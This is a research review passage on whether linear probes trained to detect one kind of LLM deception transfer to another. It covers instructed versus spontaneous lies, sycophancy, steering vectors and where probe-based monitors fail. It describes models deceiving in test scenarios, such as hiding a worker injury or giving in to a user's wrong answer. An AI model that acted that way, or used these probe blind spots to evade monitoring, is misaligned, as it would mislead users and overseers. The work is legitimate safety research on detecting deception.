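A probe trained on one kind of deception often detects another, but most studies, including Apollo's, have measured transfer in only one direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, for example, trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, by the independent researcher Josiah Luikham, measured transfer in both directions between instructed and spontaneous lies.

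### Instructed and spontaneous lies in one model

Luikham built two sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both, the system prompt describes a situation and states the true facts, and the user asks about them. The instructed set adds an order to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. In one example, the model manages delivery vehicles, one of which needed remote help to finish its job, and the user asks whether that vehicle completed the delivery autonomously. The spontaneous set gives the model a motive instead of an order. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

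GPT-4.1 mini labeled the spontaneous replies, scoring each one for fabrication and omission. Luikham dropped replies whose two scores tied and used equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies.

Luikham's main scores, 0.980 from spontaneous to instructed lies and 0.893 in the other direction, come from layer 35 of the model's 80. The gap was present at every layer Luikham tried, but its size varied a lot. These are balanced accuracies from a single random seed:

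| Layer | Instructed to instructed | Spontaneous to instructed | Spontaneous to spontaneous | Instructed to spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.922 | 0.638 |
| 35 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.873 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.851 |

The diagonal scores hardly change between layers 30 and 35, but the asymmetry drops from 0.34 to 0.11. A figure for the asymmetry between two datasets is therefore hard to interpret unless the layer is given.

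The two probes were also trained on different token positions, the instructed one on the last token of the prompt and the spontaneous one on the reply. In the instructed set, activations at the end of the prompt can reflect the instruction to lie. In the spontaneous set, they contain almost no information about whether the reply will be deceptive, and a probe trained and tested at that position had an AUROC of only 0.604. Luikham's table uses the instructed probe's best position, so training both probes on reply tokens would have made the gap larger.

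### How much of the gap is difficulty?

The probe trained on spontaneous lies scored higher on instructed lies (0.980) than on held-out spontaneous ones (0.934). The same probe produced both scores, so the difference must come from the test data, and instructed lies are easier to detect.

Difficulty might explain the entire asymmetry. Normalized transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies is 0.67, but it is undefined in the other direction because the instructed probe's measured AUROC on instructed lies is 1. The spontaneous probe's AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies corresponds to a separation of 4.37. Normalized transfer would be equal in both directions if the instructed probe's true separation on those lies were 4.37/0.67, or about 6.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999998.

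A diagonal of 0.999998 would print as 1.000, and Luikham's data could not distinguish it from 0.9999. It means one misranked honest-deceptive pair in 500,000. The class accuracies on the instructed set are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test replies of each kind, or only a few thousand pairs. The 0.999998 figure also assumes that the bell curve holds very far into its tails, which nobody has checked. The binary results are therefore equally compatible with no asymmetry beyond difficulty and with a substantial one.

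The results for types of deception look more lopsided. Luikham also trained probes to sort replies into three classes, using reply tokens in both directions:

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

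The instructed probe identified about one spontaneous fabrication in six. A lack of information in the spontaneous replies can't explain this, since a probe trained on them recovers their type fairly well. The instructed probe recognized nearly every honest reply but missed most of the deceptive ones, so it seems to have been strongly biased toward labeling replies honest. Luikham describes the transfer as no better than chance, but guessing would get about a third of each class right.

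That may be a problem with the cut-off more than with the direction. If spontaneous lies shift the probe's scores the right way, but by less than instructed lies do, a cut-off learned from instructed lies will class most spontaneous lies as honest, even if the scores still rank lies and honest replies well. The results of exactly 0.500 at layers 20 and 25 could have the same cause, because a probe that puts every reply in one class gets 0.500. Luikham warns about such collapses. An AUROC for each type and layer would show whether the ranking had failed too.

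A bad cut-off is a real failure for a working monitor. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on MASK or on simple true and false statements, then applied them to DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. In each example, the system prompt supplies facts that the reply either reports truthfully or misstates. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off to catch a chosen share of the lies, the mismatch between datasets raised the false alarm rate to impractical levels. But this kind of failure is weak evidence about which feature a probe uses.

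### Subtler traces and noisier labels

Luikham suggests that the spontaneous probe transferred better because it learned from subtler traces or noisier labels. Subtler traces could produce this asymmetry just by making the spontaneous set harder for every probe. If the spontaneous probe had learned something more general, the two probes' scores would agree more closely on instructed lies than on spontaneous ones, but we can't measure this because each probe's score on its own dataset is saturated.

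The explanation that label noise kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting doesn't work if the noise is random. Mislabeling some replies at random moves the two class averages toward each other along the line that joins them, so the difference between them shrinks but keeps its direction. It also adds scatter within each class, but along the same line, so Fisher's discriminant keeps its direction too. With a finite training set, noise makes the estimate of that direction worse.

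There also can't have been much random noise. Suppose the judge mislabeled a random fraction ε of each class. A probe that ranked the true classes perfectly would score 1 on pairs with two correct labels, 1/2 on average on pairs with one wrong label, and 0 on pairs with two wrong labels. Its AUROC would be

(1 − ε)² + ½ × 2ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε.

The spontaneous probe reached 0.981 on held-out data, so at most about 2 percent of the labels can be randomly wrong. In a separate check on 120 replies, Luikham's ratings agreed with the judge's 85 percent of the time on fabrication and 82 percent on omission. That check used a different scoring scale and included replies from a steered model, so it doesn't measure the noise in the probe's training labels.

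A better version of this explanation is that the instructed set contains a cue that the spontaneous set lacks. In the instructed set, a phrase in the prompt determines the label, so a probe can do perfectly by detecting the effects of that phrase. The spontaneous set has no such phrase, so the probe has to use something about the reply.

The spontaneous labels may also contain a cue other than deception. Luikham found that the judge sometimes scored a reply as an omission just because it left out a detail, even when the user had everything needed for an accurate answer. A probe trained on such labels might partly detect incomplete answers. Replies written under instructions to omit information would also be incomplete, so the probe would transfer well to them without detecting intent to mislead.

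### Steering favors the instructed direction

Luikham also compared the directions themselves, computing each as the difference of class means. Over the reply tokens at layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Luikham takes this as evidence of a shared component, since random directions in 8,192 dimensions would give about 0.011 (1/√8192). That baseline is too low, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that activations in a model of this width vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, and two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. The observed values are well above that too, so some overlap seems real. But cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain why a probe transfers better from one kind of deception to the other than the reverse.

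To test for causal effects, Luikham added each direction to the activations at layers 19 to 32, or subtracted it, and had the judge score the new replies for deception from 0 to 100. The directions that worked best came from the last token of the prompt:

| Prompts | Before adding | Instructed added | Spontaneous added | Before subtracting | Instructed subtracted | Spontaneous subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
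| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

(For the instructed prompts, Luikham added directions where the order was to be honest and subtracted them where the order was to deceive.)

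The instructed direction had the larger effect in six of the eight comparisons. The spontaneous direction had the larger effect in the other two, which both involved omissions on spontaneous prompts. Random directions had very little effect by comparison. Adding any of six random directions left fabrication on spontaneous prompts between 3.9 and 7.3.

Few spontaneous prompts produced fabrications to begin with, so Luikham analyzed those that did separately. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6 percent of their replies honest, compared with 86.2 percent for the spontaneous direction. These percentages match 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios, a difference of only about three. Random directions made 35 percent honest, which shows how often these unusual replies can change under any disturbance.

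Luikham suggests that instructed deception steers more strongly because it is "louder" in the model's activations. But Luikham scaled the directions to equal length before adding them, so a louder signal can't steer more strongly by making the direction longer. It might still help by making the average difference easier to estimate. Alternatively, the instructed direction may partly represent having received an order to deceive. Adding it would then resemble adding the order to the prompt, and this model has been trained heavily to follow orders. The token position would fit this explanation, since the last token of the prompt comes before any lie.

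It would also fit the geometry at that position, where the cosines between the two directions fall to 0.052 and 0.008 at layer 35. So the directions that steer best are nearly unrelated across the two settings, at least at that layer, while the directions from reply tokens overlap but steer less well. Reply-token directions also damaged the model more. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 4.81 without steering. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction raised it to 7.28 when the direction came from the prompt and to 48.17 when it came from the reply. Detection and steering therefore depend on different directions here, and the steering results can't show which feature the better probe detects.

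### What the training instruction contributes

If a probe trained on instructed deception partly detects the instruction, changing the instruction's wording should change what the probe detects. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on recited facts while varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0 percent.

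These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The prompts ranged from white lies to forged evidence, while the facts were all short statements and there were only three layers. So the result doesn't mean that training data matter little in general. The prompts are part of each dataset in a transfer matrix, and this experiment suggests that they are what distinguishes one instructed dataset from another.

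Natarajan and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the probes detect the intention to deceive, whatever the subject. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Probes trained on the standard Apollo prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and picking the best deception-specific prompts for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Choosing prompts this way inflates the average, but the choice was not just luck, because the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

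Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three on 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with 3 expected by chance, so the probes are somewhat specialized. On several test sets, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the probes scored highly. They interpret this as a shared signal of deceptive intent, but we would also expect it if those test sets were easy, because an easy test set raises the score of every probe that has any overlap with it.

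One example suggests that the standard probe may be detecting something other than deception. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. The example comes from a dataset of MASK questions about known facts. On that dataset, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than not. The best replacement, trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure, reached 0.697.

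Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The training data makes this plausible because the reply is true under both prompts, so it obeys the honest prompt and disobeys the deceptive one. Leaving out the last five tokens is meant to hide this difference from the probe, but may not do so completely. A probe that learned to detect disobedience would flag a spokesperson who tells the truth.

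In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion. In one of their datasets, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. In other datasets, they made the false answer the more likely continuation, or had the model play a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at least one of these tests.

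They also point out that when the system prompt alone predicts the label, it is unclear whether a probe tracks truth or the prompt. To fix this, they put honest and false answers under the same prompt, which asks the model to play someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed on this test. Luikham's instructed set has the same problem, which the spontaneous set largely avoids.

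In a dataset from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and the instructions supplied the labels. Between 29 and 41 percent of the replies labeled deceptive may not have been, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. A probe that detected only false answers would do no better than chance on those replies, which would limit its AUROC to roughly 0.80 to 0.86. The actual scores were 0.998 or higher, so the probes must have detected something that was present even when the model answered correctly, such as the instruction to lie or an intention that the model failed to carry out.

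### When every dataset shares a template

If the prompt determines so much of what a probe detects, a probe should transfer almost perfectly between datasets that share a prompt. This happened in *Rift*, whose six transfer scores of 1.000 all came from one template. In that template, every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question.

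Other details in *Rift* also suggest that its probes learned the template. The probe trained on geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on science at every layer, including the earliest, where activations mostly reflect wording. When *Rift* added the deception direction to honest replies, the model produced text that belonged in a story, such as "Harmony" where the answer was Mercury, rather than plausible lies. One would expect this if the direction represented the fiction game. But a direction taken from a different kind of lie worked no better, so small models may just be hard to steer this way.

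Another reason the symmetry of the matrix is uninformative is that all the scores were at the ceiling. Each domain had 12 facts, so each test compared 12 lies with 12 honest answers, or 144 pairs. If transfer produced a separation of 5 in one direction and 8 in the other, both scores would still be 1.000.

*Rift* then tested transfer between the fiction game and a bluffing game, where the model had to make the user believe something false and could invent its own lie. Transfer averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. This is better evidence of a shared feature than the perfect matrix, because the fiction template alone can't produce it. But the probes also changed, from using each activation itself to using its similarity to 48 neutral prompts, so we can't attribute the drop from 1.000 to the change of format alone.

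Prompt length is another possible shared cue, since lie prompts tended to be longer. When *Rift* padded the honest prompts to match, transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 families stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding itself strongly affected Phi-3, so the paper leaves that case unresolved. The scores for transfer between formats are averages over both directions, so they would not show if probes transferred much better from the fiction game to the bluffing game than in reverse.

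### Wrong layer or wrong direction?

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* used datasets that differ more from each other. Besides the factual questions, they included role-play scenarios and a set from MASK in which the model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. Probes were almost perfect on the factual questions but transferred poorly between datasets.

Poor transfer could be an artifact of the layer. The best layer for detecting one kind of deception may not be the best for another, so a probe might fail only because researchers read it in the wrong place. The paper separated the possibilities with three conditions:

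1. Train the probe at the best layer for the training dataset, and test it there on the other dataset.
2. Keep the same weights, but apply them to activations from the best layer for the test dataset.
3. Train a new probe on the original training data at the best layer for the test dataset.

Moving to the better layer did not help, even with retraining, which suggests that the layer was not the problem. The net change in AUROC was −0.048 for the 12-billion-parameter model and −0.028 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. The paper concludes that the failure is geometric, meaning that the directions for different kinds of deception differ.

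Retraining makes this a fairly good test, because weights learned at one layer may mean little at another. But it covered only the layer where detection on the test dataset was best, which may not be the best layer for transfer. In Luikham's table, probes trained and tested on the spontaneous dataset score almost the same at layers 30 and 35, but transfer from instructed lies rises from 0.638 to 0.873. Someone choosing a layer by its same-dataset score could easily have missed this increase.

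Calling the failure "geometric" also describes it without explaining it. In terms of the formula, the word means that the two probes' scores correlate weakly on the test data. This could happen because the model represents the two kinds of deception differently, or because one training set contains a cue that is strong at every layer. The second explanation is plausible here because, in the same paper, varying the style of the training prompts restored most of the lost performance on unfamiliar styles.

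### Can asymmetry be evidence for a cone?

The paper tests four hypotheses, which were fixed along with their predictions before the experiments began. Deception might be a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone, or a by-product of the model's uncertainty about its next word. The paper rejects the single-direction and uncertainty hypotheses.

The single-direction hypothesis predicted that a probe trained on any one dataset would reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others. This fixed threshold is too strict when the test dataset is hard. If the best possible probe separates the classes by only one standard deviation, an identical probe trained on another dataset would also score only 0.760, so the hypothesis would fail the test even if it were true. A threshold relative to the diagonal score, the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same dataset, would be fairer.

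Under the cone hypothesis, deceptive activations are combinations a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … of several basic directions v₁, v₂ and so on, with no negative weights. In a subspace, the weights can also be negative. The cone hypothesis needed two kinds of evidence, asymmetric transfer and a comparison of how well two methods reconstruct the activations. The methods were non-negative matrix factorization, which can only add components, and principal component analysis, which can also subtract them.

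Suppose omissions use only v₁ while fabrications use both v₁ and v₂, so that one kind of deception contains the other. If the activations scatter in the same way in both datasets, any asymmetry in the AUROCs comes from difficulty rather than from the containment that the asymmetry test is meant to detect. The example with class differences of (2, 2) and (2, 0) is itself a small cone, and its asymmetry also came from difficulty.

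A cone can produce asymmetry that remains after normalization if one dataset mixes several kinds of deception and so scatters differently, as in the earlier example of lies and omissions. But that example did not require non-negative weights, so a subspace would give the same result. Even a single direction gives unequal AUROCs when one dataset is noisier. Since all three geometries can produce asymmetry under ordinary conditions, observing it is almost no evidence for the cone over the other two.

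The reconstruction test is more relevant because it concerns the sign of the weights, which is all that distinguishes a cone from a subspace. The transfer matrix can also provide some evidence about signs. If the basic directions are at most 90 degrees apart and the activations vary equally in every direction, then any two combinations with non-negative weights are also at most 90 degrees apart, so no probe should score below 0.5 on another kind of deception. An inversion (a score below 0.5) would therefore be evidence against a cone of this sort, but an asymmetric pair of scores above 0.5 would not be evidence either way.

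## Do probes for lying detect sycophancy, and the reverse?

In the most careful test so far, probes for lying did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic answers, and probes trained on sycophantic answers did little better than chance at detecting other lies. This is surprising because a sycophantic answer can be a lie. If a model answers A when asked a question neutrally, but D when the user says the answer is D, it may be telling the user something it would otherwise deny.

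### Five kinds of truth and one kind of sycophancy

Ying and colleagues ran this test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their true and false statements cover five kinds of truth. Four of these are empirical statements about the world (Paris is the capital of France), definitional statements that are true because of what words mean (a triangle has three sides), logical statements that follow by inference, and fictional statements that hold within a story (Peter Pan can fly). Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true and false statements in these four groups, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Each group has about 600 true and 600 false statements. In every example, the user asks for a fact and the model's reply is the statement.

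Some false versions add "not", some change a number, and some swap in wrong information, so a probe can't do well just by detecting negation. In the ethical group, the user instead describes an action, and the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

The model wrote its own replies for the sycophancy set. The researchers took science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded the model's answers. They then asked each question again with a short biography in which the user claims expertise, for instance as a physics professor at Stanford, and states an answer. In a sycophantic example, the user states an answer that differs from the model's first one, and the model switches to it. In the matching honest example, the same user states the model's first answer, and the model gives it again.

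The model therefore agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe can't use agreement to tell them apart. Agreement is a usable cue in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where every sycophantic reply echoes the user but only 29 percent of the candid ones do. A probe that detected only echoing would rank every sycophantic reply above the candid replies that contradict the user and level with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. Their best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples from its training domains, so it must have used something more. On arithmetic, which was absent from the training data, the best score was 0.879. If honest agreement is equally common in the arithmetic set, echoing alone would account for nearly all of that score. A probe that relied on echoing couldn't detect lies told to a user who has stated no opinion.

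The switched answers in Ying and colleagues' dataset are less clearly lies. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched on only 8.5 percent of questions, and more often when it had been less confident of its original answer. It may sometimes have deferred sincerely, as a student might defer to a professor on a hard physics question. To guard against this, the researchers kept only questions where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5, and separately only those it had originally answered correctly. The results were similar. The correctness filter is more informative because it leaves only sycophantic answers that are false and honest answers that are true, so a probe that tracked falsehood should separate them whatever the model's reason for switching.

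### Near chance in both directions

The main matrix comes from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All the diagonal scores are above 0.95, and the five truth types transfer well to one another, but not to or from sycophancy:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Truth types | Sycophancy | about 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | Definitional statements | 0.60 |

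An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a separation of 0.18, and 0.60 to a separation of 0.36. When a probe is tested on the same type of data it was trained on, the separation is at least 2.33, so normalized transfer is at most about 0.08 from the truth types to sycophancy and 0.15 from sycophancy to definitional statements. Both are so low that we can infer little from the difference between them. A probe trained on sycophancy separates the sycophantic answers very well, so difficulty can't explain why probes trained on the truth types fail on them.

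The choice of layer may have contributed. Ying and colleagues picked layer 33 because probes transferred best among the truth types there. That choice favors the truth-type scores over the sycophancy ones.

The two kinds of data also have very different formats. A truth-type reply is usually a complete statement, while a sycophantic reply picks a letter after a biography, a question and four options. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for factual statements, truth probes trained with and without a request to judge whether the statement is correct were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained without the request scored lower on activations from prompts that included it, but their performance didn't collapse. So a change of format can explain some loss of transfer, though a small change like this doesn't seem to produce a drop from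 0.99 to 0.55.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea that low transfer means separate mechanisms. It attributes an earlier finding that sycophancy and truth directions overlap little to prompt format. It found that many of the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) contribute to both tasks when the tasks use identical templates.

A useful control would test the truth probes on right and wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions, without a biography or a stated opinion. If the probes failed there too, the format would be the problem, but if they succeeded, their earlier failure would have something to do with the user's opinion.

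### The same test on base and chat models

Ying and colleagues also repeated the test on base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers turn these into chat models by post-training them to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The researchers trained probes on the four truth types other than ethics and tested them on sycophancy:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
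| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern, and so did transfer from sycophancy to the truth types. (These probes had a heavier penalty on large weights than those in the main matrix, which may be why the 70B chat model scores 0.62 here instead of about 0.55.)

This comparison changes the model while holding the data nearly fixed. The truth-type statements contain the same words, and so the same surface cues, for the base and chat versions. The score still differs between the two versions, so the datasets alone don't determine transfer. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference either, since the best layer was the same for both versions and the base models transferred better across layers.

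However, the sycophancy data may have differed between the chat and base models. Ying and colleagues say that the model under study produced the replies, but not whether they generated new ones for each base model. If they reused the chat model's replies, the labels record which answers the chat model had switched. The base model received those answers as input instead of generating them, and it might have preferred some of the "sycophantic" ones all along. If they generated new replies, the labels fit each model, but the two models would have switched answers on different questions, so the change in transfer would partly reflect a change in the data. The comparison therefore shows that the model matters, but not how much of the change comes from post-training moving the representation of sycophancy.

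The score could also fall because sycophancy is harder to detect in the chat model, but the change in difficulty would have to be extreme. For the 70B model, the separation fell from 0.91 in the base model to 0.43 in the chat model. If these probes also reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 when trained and tested on sycophancy in the chat model, the same AUROC in the base model would have to be at least 0.9997 for normalized transfer to be equal in the two models.

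Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. On all six test datasets, accuracy was within 4 percentage points of a probe trained on the chat model itself. For statements about cities, the base model's probe was slightly more accurate, at 95.9 percent compared with 94.7 percent.

Post-training left the truth direction mostly intact but changed the direction for refusing requests. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of the harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8 percent. If the truth directions in the sycophancy experiment were as stable as this one, most of the change there must have been in the sycophancy directions.

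Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of lying, and they suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Testing that explanation requires an experiment that changes the geometry of these representations and measures the effect on sycophancy. The difference in representation could also arise because post-training teaches a model to give more weight to what users say. If a chat model has adopted the expert's answer as its own, it would no longer represent that answer as false, and a probe for lying would be right not to flag it.

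The result is also less robust outside the Llama family. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference between base and chat appeared only with the heavier penalty on large weights. Work by Holstege and colleagues suggests that the penalty can affect which of several available features a probe uses.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophancy may also be too varied for one probe to detect. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B using five sycophancy datasets and five deception datasets. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The deception datasets showed no such clusters, and transfer across all ten datasets was uneven.

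The individual scores are imprecise because the sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples. Three of the five sets also come from a single benchmark, ELEPHANT, so shared prompts or labeling alone could make them cluster. ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image by affirming them or not challenging them. Such a reply may contain no false statement for a lying probe to detect.

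*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy using nearly the same conversation format. In factual sycophancy, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, the user objects, and the assistant gives in. In opinion sycophancy, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant takes a neutral position, the user objects, and the assistant adopts the opinion. The objection is one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's not true."

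GPT-5-mini wrote the conversations up to the objection, and the model under study wrote the final reply. GPT-5 then labeled each reply as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. For each model and each kind of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations with the same average length. They trained probes on the activations at the token that ends the final reply.

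Baez and colleagues report the AUROCs below. They don't calculate normalized transfer, but it follows from their scores.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Diagonal AUROC of test set | Normalized transfer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | Factual | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
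| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The probe trained on opinions transfers better in Llama, but the probe trained on facts transfers better in Gemma.

In Gemma, the factual probe transfers better than the opinion probe when each is compared with the probe trained on the test dataset. The factual probe scores 0.02 lower than the opinion probe on opinion sycophancy, while the opinion probe scores 0.11 lower than the factual probe on factual sycophancy. Baez and colleagues see little asymmetry because they compare each probe's score on the other dataset with its score on the dataset it was trained on. By that measure, the factual probe drops by 0.07 and the opinion probe by 0.06.

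### Does one kind of sycophancy contain the other?

The Llama and Gemma scores suggest opposite conclusions about which kind of sycophancy is broader, and both can't be true of sycophancy in general. In the earlier example of lies and omissions, the broader training set transferred better. By the same reasoning, the Llama scores would imply that opinion sycophancy includes whatever makes up factual sycophancy, plus something more, and the Gemma scores would imply that factual sycophancy includes opinion sycophancy.

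Each could still be true of one model's representations. The trouble is that the two matrices also come from different data, because each model wrote its own replies. The models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Gave in on facts | Gave in on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 25.9% |

In both models, the probe that transferred better was trained on the kind of sycophancy the model showed more often. With only two models, this may be a coincidence. Each final dataset also has equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, but 500 examples drawn from the 2,201 replies where Gemma gave in on facts may differ in kind from 500 drawn from the 595 where it gave in on opinions.

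The wording of the replies is another possible explanation. Baez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the replies, without any activations. On Gemma's replies it scored 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. On Llama's it scored 0.88 and 0.84. In the examples they print, Gemma's non-sycophantic replies to a factual objection and to an opinion objection both open with "Okay, I understand you disagree." A probe that detected a few stock phrases like this would transfer well between the two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma, but might transfer badly in a model with more varied phrasing.

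The labels may follow the wording too. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 88 percent of a sample of 100 replies. If GPT-5 had mislabeled the other 12 percent at random, a probe could not have scored much above 0.88, yet Gemma's factual probe scored 0.98. The disagreements probably follow a consistent pattern that the probe can pick up. It would help to know whether the word-based classifier shows the same asymmetry in transfer as the probes. If it does, the asymmetry can be explained without referring to the model's concept of sycophancy.

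Chance is a smaller problem, although the tables don't include confidence intervals. Each score averages five random splits, with about 100 test examples in each. If we treat the five test sets as independent, the gap between the two directions has a standard error of roughly 0.034 in Llama and 0.021 in Gemma. The gaps of 0.09 and 0.04 are then about 2.6 and 1.9 standard errors, so the reversal is likely but not certain. This calculation accounts only for the choice of test examples, and a new set of prompts or a different judge could change the scores by more.

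Running both models on the same transcripts would help separate these explanations. If the favored direction of transfer still reversed, the models would be the cause. But at least one model would be processing replies it hadn't generated, as in one version of the comparison between base and chat models.

### Steering and double dissociation

Baez and colleagues take their test for separate representations from cognitive science. A brain injury might leave a patient able to read words but not to recognize faces. Recognizing faces may just be harder, so this patient alone doesn't show that the two abilities depend on different processes. A second patient with the opposite problem makes that explanation much less likely. Psychologists call the pair of findings a double dissociation. The equivalent in a language model would be to change factual sycophancy without changing opinion sycophancy,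 and also to do the reverse.

Low transfer between probes can't meet this standard, because a probe only reads activations and doesn't impair anything. Steering is closer to the original idea. For each kind of sycophancy, the researchers computed a steering vector as the difference of class means, then added it at various strengths while the model wrote its reply. The table shows the largest resulting change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points:

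| Model | Test conversations | Vector from the same kind | Vector from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.84, and each works about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. These results agree with the high transfer between Gemma's probes, but don't show the asymmetry seen in normalized transfer. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11, and the vectors work less well on the other kind than on their own.

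Llama's results still don't show a double dissociation, because only the opinion vector is clearly selective. It changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11, while the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19. Factual sycophancy in Llama seems hard to change with any vector, which may be why the opinion vector looks so selective.

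As with AUROC, which direction of transfer looks stronger depends on whether we correct for this difference. The factual vector had a 19-point effect on opinion sycophancy, while the opinion vector had an 11-point effect on factual sycophancy. But the opinion vector achieved 50 percent of the matching vector's effect, compared with 32 percent for the factual vector. The 11-point figure is also less reliable, because a straight line relating steering strength to the sycophancy rate explained only about half of the variation in that condition, compared with more than 90 percent in the others.

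Baez and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama with both vectors at once, each at its own strength. The lowest rates they reached without damaging too many replies were 9 percent for factual and 7 percent for opinion sycophancy. A single vector computed from both kinds of examples reached 11 and 14 percent. The improvement on opinions is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy separately. Adjusting two strengths gives many more settings to try than adjusting one, so the best result would tend to be better even if both vectors were noisy estimates of the same direction.

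## Do probes carry over between reward hacking and other misbehavior?

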